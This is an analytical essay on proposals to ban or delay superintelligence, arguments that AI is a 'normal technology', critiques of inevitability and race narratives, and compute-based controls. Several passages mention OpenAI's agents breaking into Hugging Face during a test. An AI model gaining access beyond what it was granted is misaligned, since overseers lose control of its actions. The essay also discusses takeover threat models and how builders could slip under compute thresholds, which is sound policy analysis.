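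A June 2026 commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that Britain first ban the development of superintelligence on its own soil, then gather a coalition of states to seek a worldwide ban. A national ban would not by itself protect Britain from a system built elsewhere, as the commentary acknowledges, but it would make Britain's request to other countries more credible.

The proposal with the widest public support is a single sentence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Max Tegmark leads, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The first signatories, whom Hardin (2026) lists in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call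 for a Prohibition*, included Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The total had passed 50,000 when the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute was listing 134,015 signatures. (The statement's own website has also shown 71,390, which may be an older count.)

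According to Fortune (2025), a poll released with the statement found that 64 per cent of American adults thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the existing, unregulated development of advanced AI. Tegmark concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because the 95 per cent includes anyone who would be content with some regulation. The 64 per cent figure better measures support for a prohibition.

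The statement's first condition could be very hard to meet. If Yudkowsky is right that there is no safe way to test a lethal superintelligence, scientists would have to reach their consensus without seeing one work. They would need a much deeper understanding of how AI systems think, and until they had it, a conditional ban would in effect be indefinite.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in both the United States and Britain were seeking bans by 8 September 2026. On the day Miotti's TIME article appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Developers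 would then need approval before deployment, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that is capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second part of the definition resembles Yudkowsky's "dangerous level of intelligence". It would be hard to enforce because officials would have to recognise the ability before anyone had used it, and Yudkowsky thinks the critical try is hard to pass for the same reason. The temporary pause partly avoids this problem because it would stop work on the most advanced systems without waiting for proof of what they could do. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled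 to agree on much milder rules.

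## The case that the future is still open

People who want to win the race to superintelligence and people who want to stop it mostly agree that its arrival would decide everything at once. Some critics reply that AI will transform the world slowly, with many chances to correct mistakes. Others say that the inevitability of powerful AI is a story told by companies that profit from it. The two criticisms are independent, and the people who make them disagree about policy.

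### From invention to diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. They made this case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they don't think the technology determines in advance what society will do with it. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

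The forecast rests on a theory of how innovations spread. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, that let AI do more. Innovation is the making of products from those methods. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into real use, comes last. It begins when individuals take up the products, and continues as organisations and laws adapt to them. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give an example, a measure and some obstacles for each stage:

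| Stage | Example | How people measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding onto the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability, last-mile problems |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

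An AI that passes the bar exam, for example, has completed only the first stage. Practicing law is different from answering exam questions, so somebody still has to build a research tool that doesn't make up cases. Lawyers then have to learn when to trust it, and a firm that bills by the hour has to decide what to charge for work that now takes minutes. Factory owners had a similar experience with electricity. Replacing the steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until they rearranged the building and the work.

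Narayanan and Kapoor think most people who describe AI adoption as rapid are confusing access with use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. In his slides, Narayanan puts generative AI's share of American working hours at 0.5 to 3.5 per cent, although about 40 per cent of adults were using it. These figures are more than a year old. They are good evidence that adoption started slowly, but we can't tell from them how long it will stay slow.

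Slow adoption can also hold back invention. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which takes time. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, asks what would happen if systems got better at transferring skills from areas where data is plentiful to areas where it isn't. An AI that had mastered programming might then need very little practice at booking travel, and the need for real-world practice would slow progress much less.

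### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against the idea of decisive power by distinguishing capability from power. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are "slippery concepts" that blur the two. Capability is what a system can do, while power is the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI that is brilliant at strategy but has no bank account, machinery or permission to send messages has plenty of capability and hardly any power. People decide how much power to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design, because they lie outside the system.

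They also argue that AI should be compared with a trained team that has good software, not with an unaided person, because people use tools, including AI. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat such teams at forecasting events like elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They say chess is different because raw computation helps a machine so much there. Clear evidence that AI had beaten these teams at either task would weaken this part of their case.

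The distinction defeats any argument that a system will be dominant simply because it is smarter, including Harris's calculation about 20,000 years of thinking in a week. But it doesn't show that people will keep power from capable systems. An agent that can spend money and change files is more useful than one that has to ask first, so companies have a reason to grant those permissions. A capable system may also gain access that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That incident is hard to square with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in their guide that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". They could answer that running an agent in a test is already deployment, but that would leave little time between development and danger.

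*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It concludes that the West must keep control of AI's direction.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay for the Knight Institute, they contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting who has dangerous capabilities. Nuclear nonproliferation has been somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent for AI. The core techniques are widely known, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. A government that relied on restricting access would have to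 keep tightening its rules, and one discovery that made training cheap could leave the public exposed and unprepared.

Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent is computer security. For years, anybody has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders used the same tools, had better access to their own systems than attackers did, and fixed the flaws. Companies also paid outsiders to report weaknesses. The transition was painful, and at one stage 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites offline, but nobody had to ban the tools. For biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders and tracking of dangerous materials. Both measures would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

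They concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, so the slow adoption that protects jobs gives no protection against misuse. They also concede that governments have so far done little to build resilience, which requires new laws, budgets and cooperation between many agencies.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the case for inevitability. They write that dangerous capabilities will "inevitably become widely available", which is close to Amodei's reason for thinking that AI development can't be stopped. But he concludes that democracies should lead, while they conclude that schools, hospitals and power companies should prepare.

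Resilience also requires that somebody survives to recover. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack because its staff and backups survive. Yudkowsky fears a failure that leaves nobody to make the repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, and that keeping control of AI doesn't look especially hard, even without alignment. They therefore deny that society will face a hostile superintelligence, rather than claiming it could recover from one.

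If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, drastic precautions would do harm. Many plans to defend against superintelligence concentrate power in a few companies and government offices. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would make society less resilient and encourage abuse by the people in charge. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, notes that this is not an argument against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

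### What changed in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the position and announced a research organisation called STABL. They sort opinions on a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. They write that many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously but ignore the bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing capabilities down. People in the opposite corner see the bottlenecks clearly and want to protect existing professions and rules from disruption.

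Kapoor and colleagues want more work from people who take both sides of the debate seriously. In their example from medicine, one side predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and the other replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow, but would also ask how to make testing faster without making it less safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position most on AI that automates AI research. In the 2025 guide, they said that they hardly discussed it because it would not lead to superintelligence, and that the field was nowhere close to it anyway. They acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. By November 2026, they had made measuring progress towards it the first item on their research agenda. They still doubt that it is close. In their first tests, expert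 reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents had written. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

They have also become less relaxed about institutions. The 2025 essay said that keeping control of AI did not require "drastic policy interventions", and Narayanan's slides described preparation for catastrophic risks as "on track". The 2026 article calls for "dramatic institutional change" and describes resilience as the most neglected defence. A society could keep control of AI and still need to rebuild its institutions, so these statements are compatible, but the later ones are more urgent. Kapoor and colleagues still hold their central claim that people and organisations, more than capabilities, will set the pace of change.

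Automated research would weaken that claim even if every bottleneck stayed in place. A hospital that needs five years to adapt to each important new capability can keep up if one arrives every five years. But if one arrives every six months, ten will be in progress or waiting by the time the hospital has adapted to the first. Slow adoption then delays the hospital's defences, while attackers can use each new capability at once. So although slow adoption gives society time to correct its mistakes with AI, it could also leave society badly behind.

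### Who gains from inevitability

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, is more concerned with who benefits when people think AGI is coming than with how fast AI will spread. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for Noema, he writes that executives mean "you can't stop us" when they say nobody can stop progress, and he accuses them of presenting their own decisions as a force of nature.

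O'Sullivan thinks the story benefits AI companies in several ways. A company that says it is building humanity's last invention can attract investment that its profits wouldn't justify. If it also warns that the invention might kill everyone, it can pose as the only responsible guardian and point to less careful rivals as a reason to hurry. Meanwhile, the public worries about a future superintelligence instead of the software that already sets the pace of warehouse work and identifies protesters. He adds that forecasters have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century. That record is a good reason to distrust any particular date, but a weaker reason to think that AGI will never come, because AI can now do far more than when most of those forecasters were writing.

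Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, goes further in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near. If she's right, "AI is inevitable" has no clear meaning. But even without the term, one could still ask whether somebody will build a machine that does most cognitive tasks as well as a person.

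The best-documented part of this critique concerns the race with China. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it ties their commercial success to national security and wins them government support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the history. It draws on *When the chips are down*, a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, which the article's author co-wrote. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited in the article, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for AGI and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In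 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California safety-testing bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home. A single product could set off such talk. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) recall that within days of the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a new model in January 2025, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, was repeating the phrase "Sputnik moment".

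China's government doesn't appear to be racing to build AGI. Transformer reports that its AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of its national strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on getting AI into industry. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. It also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state-led AGI programme would probably require. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI. So there is much better evidence that China has no crash programme than that it isn't competing at all.

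*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that the race to AGI "that exists" is mainly between companies based in the United States. If so, the US government could slow those companies down by law without waiting for a treaty, which would undermine a common excuse for inaction.

O'Sullivan would welcome such laws, and suggests that developers might have to demonstrate safety before deployment and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of restricting what companies may release when no one has yet shown harm. O'Sullivan sees building AGI as a political choice that the public could refuse, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan mostly want to shape what happens after the capabilities arrive.

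### Self-serving claims can be true

If the head of an AI company would call AGI inevitable whether or not it was, the statement is no evidence either way and shouldn't change a listener's estimate. Similarly, a surgeon who is paid for every operation has a reason to recommend surgery, so the patient has a reason to get a second opinion, but may still need the operation. Lowering the estimate that AGI is inevitable takes evidence about the world, such as China's planning documents.

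The race story serves more than one interest. Transformer notes that Anthropic uses it to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling its technology abroad. The article also accepts that some people who tell the story believe it.

O'Sullivan's account fits people who say both that AI is dangerous and that they must build it, but it fits less well people who only warn of the danger, such as Yudkowsky and MIRI. They sell no AI and want governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence, so they reject inevitability, as O'Sullivan does. O'Sullivan points out that wealthy donors have paid for much of the work on these risks. That is a reason to check the work, but it doesn't make the work industry marketing.

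Some people who warn about AI give something up to do it. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) links to a September news report about an Anthropic researcher who resigned and warned against self-improving AI. Someone who gives up a good job to say this is more likely to be sincere than someone who is raising money. Still, people who leave can have mixed motives. According to Transformer, the fund that Aschenbrenner started after leaving OpenAI now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

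### How the belief could make itself true

A better form of the argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that if enough people believe AGI is inevitable, they may stop doing the things that would have prevented it. In O'Sullivan's account, investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the laboratories they expect to build it, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI research lose staff and funding. All this brings AGI closer, which makes the forecast more convincing and attracts more money. If AGI then arrives, that won't prove it was inevitable, because the forecast helped to cause it.

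What governments expect of each other can change what they do, even when their interests stay the same. Suppose that each of two governments values a joint halt at 10. A government that halts alone loses 5, and one that carries on gets 0 whatever the other does. If *p* is the chance that the other government will halt, then halting is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than carrying on only if *p* is more than one third. Two governments that think a joint halt is hopeless will both carry on, and each will see the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. If each had thought there was an even chance that the other would halt, both would have halted.

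The example depends on the governments preferring a joint halt to every other outcome. If carrying on while the other halts were worth 20, each would carry on even if it were certain the other would halt. To halt together, they would then need a way to detect and punish cheating.

Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that American talk of a race could start one with China in the same way. Transformer reported some evidence for this. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one person's remark. The two governments have since begun a dialogue on AI, so talk of a race hasn't ruled out cooperation.

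Disbelief in AGI can also remove resistance to it. People who think AGI is only a marketing slogan have no reason to campaign for a treaty against it. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* says the left has largely refused to engage seriously with the subject and has ceded the debate to the right. A critic who persuades the public that inevitability is a sales pitch may therefore help the companies, unless the public also believes that somebody could build AGI.

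Resistance could achieve more if powerful AI is expensive to build. Governments have held back from feasible technologies before. A company that needs scarce chips, willing engineers and billions of dollars from investors depends on many people who could refuse. A government that pays for its own data centres depends on fewer people. If training became cheap, a small group could go ahead despite everyone else's doubts.

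## Will powerful AI be built whatever anyone does?

People who call powerful AI inevitable may mean that physics allows it, so somebody will eventually build it. They may instead mean that competition favours whoever builds it, or that nobody can even delay it. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

### Possible, favoured or unstoppable

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that people will eventually obtain every important capability that physically possible technology could give them, provided that scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". If every government refused to fund AI while work on chips, mathematics and neuroscience went on, each advance in those fields would make AI a little easier to build. Eventually a tiny effort would be enough to finish it, so funding decisions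 would affect only when it was built.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to reach it but never do so, even though research continued, for example if a ban on superintelligence held forever while other science went on. Bostrom also points out that people can obtain a capability without using it.

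The conjecture has no date, so a government can't use it to judge whether to expect superintelligence in five years or five hundred. *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay against the idea that superintelligence is bound to come, criticizes people for moving from "eventually" to "now". Everyone will die someday, but that is no reason to die today. The essay suggests attaching a number of years to the word "inevitable", so that calling AGI "5-inevitable" is a claim others can check.

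Competition could bring powerful AI sooner. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a theory called military–economic adaptationism, in which economic and military rivalry pushes societies onto the same technological path even though nobody plans it. For example, a kingdom might ban firearms for generations, until a neighbour with muskets invades. A historian of the royal court would see people making free choices, while a historian comparing kingdoms over five centuries would see guns spreading everywhere. Dafoe thinks both views can be right, depending mainly on the scale of the history being studied.

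Dafoe's mechanism favours only technologies that help the people who adopt them. If MIRI is right that superintelligence would probably destroy its makers, no deep economic force pulls anyone towards it, as *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues. They might still build it by mistake. The mechanism also rewards and punishes societies only after they have chosen whether to adopt a technology, and no country has yet lost a war because it lacked superintelligence. AI companies and governments are acting on what they expect competition to reward, and they could be wrong.

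Hardly anyone defends the claim that nobody can delay AI. Even Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws to slow the most advanced work, but rejects a halt. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI that designs its own successor as "not inevitable". In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, calls superhuman AGI "far from inevitable" and wants governments to prevent it.

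### How many builders, and how determined

How likely powerful AI is to be built within a given period depends on how many builders are trying and how likely each is to succeed. Suppose *n* builders each have an independent chance *p* of succeeding in any year. The probability that none has succeeded after *T* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿᵀ. With five builders at 10 per cent a year, the probability that none has succeeded after ten years is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. With two builders at 2 per cent a year, it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent.

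Chance that nobody has built it after ten years:

| | Each has a 10% chance a year | Each has a 2% chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| Five builders | 0.5% | 36% |
| Two builders | 12% | 67% |

The percentages are invented, but policy can change both inputs. Export controls on chips reduce the number of builders. Licensing, legal liability and taxes make success less profitable, so each builder tries less hard.

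The same formula shows why a company may think that dropping out would be pointless. If one of the five determined builders drops out, the chance that nobody succeeds in ten years rises only from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, and the average wait for the first success rises from 2.4 years to 2.9. If all five carry on but a law cuts each one's yearly chance of success to 2 per cent, the average wait rises to more than ten years. Restraining every company is therefore a very different policy from restraint by one, and we can infer little about whether it would work from evidence that restraint by one company fails.

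*On Inevitability* undercounts the companies at the frontier. It counts only two, both in the same city, with a small group of researchers who move between them and costs in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia once wanted and which even North Korea managed to build. But according to Our World in Data, the seven models with the highest estimated training computation come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic is a fifth American company, and Chinese laboratories trail these five. However, the formula leaves out the fact that all five American companies answer to the same government.

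### What independence hides

Builders' chances of success are correlated because they face the same scientific problem. Suppose there is an even chance that current methods lead to AGI. If they do, each of five builders has a 20 per cent chance of success a year, and if they don't, nobody has any. So each builder's chance in the first year is 10 per cent on average. If five builders each had an independent 10 per cent chance every year, the chance that nobody had succeeded after ten years would be 0.5 per cent. Here it is slightly more than 50 per cent, because if current methods don't work, all five builders lack the same idea. A long list of competitors is therefore weaker evidence that AGI is coming than it looks. But if one builder succeeds, the others will probably follow quickly.

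Builders also affect one another. A company that announces a breakthrough may frighten its rivals into spending more, and theft of its methods can turn a distant follower into a serious competitor. Restraint can also spread. If investors lose confidence in one AI company, they may sell shares in all of them, and a government that imposes a safety rule on one company can impose it on the rest. As the previous section explained, believing that powerful AI is inevitable can also raise every builder's chances of producing it.

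Finally, the formula keeps each yearly chance fixed, although better methods and cheaper chips tend to raise it. If the yearly chance for each of the five builders rose from 2 to 10 per cent within a few years, a forecast based on the first year would greatly underestimate the chance that one of them builds powerful AI.

### Technologies that people left alone

The research group AI Impacts, which Grace co-founded, has looked for cases in which people gave up a technology they could have gained from. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines such a case as one where somebody could expect substantial gains but held back because of harm to others. The figures for money and lives in the last three rows below are estimates from the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

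| Technology | What people gave up | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning people | A way for some infertile people to have genetically related children | Yes, for nearly 30 years so far |
| Biological weapons | A cheap means of mass killing | In most countries, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | For decades in some countries, but not in others |
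| Geoengineering (cooling the planet on purpose) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Yes for large-scale use, no for research |
| Infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Until several vaccines had passed ordinary trials |

Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and a Chinese team cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. Countries have refrained from human cloning without a binding worldwide treaty. Grace adds that hardly any country pursues human genetic modification, although it might make that country more competitive, and that China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. These cases show that rivals can each decide not to pursue a technology when scientists and the public find it repugnant. But the comparison with AI is weak, because a cloned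 child would take twenty years to be of any economic use, while AI companies already have paying customers.

Biological weapons are a better test because they involve military rivalry. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and the 1972 convention banned such weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted this only in 1992. The United States kept to its decision despite Soviet cheating, partly because it still had nuclear weapons and its generals thought germs unreliable in battle. A government that expected AI to give its rival decisive power would not have these reasons for restraint. But a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is much harder to disguise than a weapons laboratory, which can pass for a vaccine factory.

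Nuclear power resembles AI in needing large, visible and expensive sites. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Companies then built fewer plants and learned less about building them cheaply, so restrictions on use also slowed development. But Italy's ban on nuclear power did not stop France from building reactors. A similar gap in regulation would matter more for AI, because a single AI system might endanger everyone, whereas two power plants are only roughly twice as dangerous as one. Even if regulators controlled AI as well as they have controlled reactors, one reckless country could still cause a disaster.

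Climate scientists and activists stopped most geoengineering work at the research stage by making it taboo. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Such a taboo depends on the field being small enough for a few respected people to set its norms. AI research has long been too big for that, and huge numbers of people have built careers on it.

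Drug companies could have tested Covid vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, and AI Impacts thinks this might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month. The companies waited because ethics boards disapproved. Board members are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they tend to refuse. A licensing office for AI would probably develop the same habit. This is the most encouraging case for people who want to hold AI back, because rich companies obeyed regulators even with enormous sums at stake.

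The sums are a poor measure of what drug companies stood to gain, though, because most of the benefit of faster vaccines would have gone to the public. No company could have collected a trillion dollars for it. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting strong temptation. An AI company can charge for its product, so it has more to lose by holding back.

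Grace's longer list suggests that even strong incentives often work slowly. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were then killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin was eventually developed, so its history is evidence only that people can leave a valuable technology alone for about a decade.

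The Industrial Revolution offers the most worrying precedent for advocates of restraint. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating and later restricted exports of machinery, but Samuel Slater left for America in 1789 having memorized the design of a cotton mill. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses this failure to argue that restrictions on AI might delay its economic effects, but probably not by several decades. It considers steam engines and spinning machines closer to AI than most regulated technologies are, because few other inventions have had the potential to multiply what an economy can produce.

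Britain, however, was trying to stop foreigners from copying machines that already worked. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread. Innovation needs capital, educated workers and stable laws, and countries that flout international norms seldom have all three. Imitators can start with a working design that they know is profitable. If this is right, restraint is most likely to work before anyone has built powerful AI.

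### Chips, data centres and algorithms

Inspectors can count AI chips more easily than they can detect new ideas in a laboratory. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from MIRI, explains why governments could still control the computation, or "compute", that goes into AI. A handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives this complexity and centralisation as the main reason that monitoring is feasible. Aguirre would cap the computation that anyone may use to train or run AI, and build part of the enforcement into the chips, much as phone makers build security features into phones.

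Control is far easier before somebody has trained a dangerous model than afterwards. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips in a single cluster can run it. A top open model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training leaves copies on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Smugglers can also hide chips, and better ways of training across many small sites could let a builder avoid large data centres.

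A harder problem is that training a model of a given ability takes less and less computation. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the amount needed by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁷ operations today and a law restricts only training runs above 10²⁵, builders could make the model without breaching the limit after a little over four years at the slow rate, or after less than fourteen months at the fast rate.

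This erosion seems to be well under way, judging by the AI companies' own figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that outsiders have usually overestimated these figures and that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in ability. California's law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish warned that this threshold alone could miss powerful models, and said that Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ since June.

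These are still large projects. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40 per cent of the time performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore occupy about 8,000 such chips for a year, which is hard to hide. But if algorithms became ten times as efficient every year, then after three years eight chips could produce the same result in a year, and inspectors would be unlikely to find them.

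"Most" also allows for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on counting chips. A commenter under the post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10²⁶, according to an estimate published by Our World in Data. The computation used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Companies would hardly spend so much on chips if algorithms had made them unnecessary, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

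Researchers need chips to find better algorithms because they have to test many ideas, most of which fail. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If AI multiplies the labour by ten and the company also has ten times the compute, progress is ten times as fast. If a law holds research compute fixed, the same increase in labour makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, but any model in which ideas need testing gives a similar result. METR's account credits AI labour with 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute look more promising than that account suggests.

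This suggests limiting a company's total research computation, not just its biggest training run. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose counting all the computation companies spend on making AI more capable. Deciding what counts is difficult because a company might relabel an experiment as safety work or product development. They would therefore rather include some harmless work by mistake than leave out useful capabilities research.

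Regulators could also limit results instead of inputs. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The data don't show how much of this came from better algorithms and how much from more chips. Kaplan finds the measure useful for research but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It does not reflect the second stage of training, when models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

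### Delay and prevention

Preventing AI forever is much harder than delaying it. If two builders each have a 2 per cent chance of succeeding in any year, both will probably fail for ten years, but the chance that both fail drops to 13 per cent over fifty years and 2 per cent over a century. Permanent prevention requires the yearly chance to keep shrinking. If the combined chance started at 10 per cent and halved every year, the probability that nobody ever succeeded would be about 81 per cent. Algorithmic progress raises the yearly chance, which is why Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need limits on research as well as on chips. Governments would have to keep track of researchers and perhaps interview them about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them secretly, but it would no longer need them once AI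 could do the research itself.

Grace criticises people who treat a temporary delay as worthless. A patient who will die eventually still benefits from twenty more years, and researchers who don't yet know how to align a superintelligence could use even five. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models this idea mathematically. In the model, a society learns about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Development is risky because nobody can undo it, while waiting delays benefits that people want sooner. Slowing down today has what economists call option value, because it preserves the choice to stop tomorrow if bad news arrives.

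*Technology Speed Limits* also argues that the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even without that incident, a good outcome wouldn't prove that caution was a mistake, any more than a year without a fire proves that insurance was a waste of money. But a pause that starts too early may use up public patience before researchers have the systems they most need to study.

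A ban can also delay powerful AI by less time than the ban lasts. If governments forbid large training runs while factories keep making chips and researchers keep publishing, AI developers will be able to catch up quickly when the ban ends. A five-year ban might then delay superintelligence by only two or three years.

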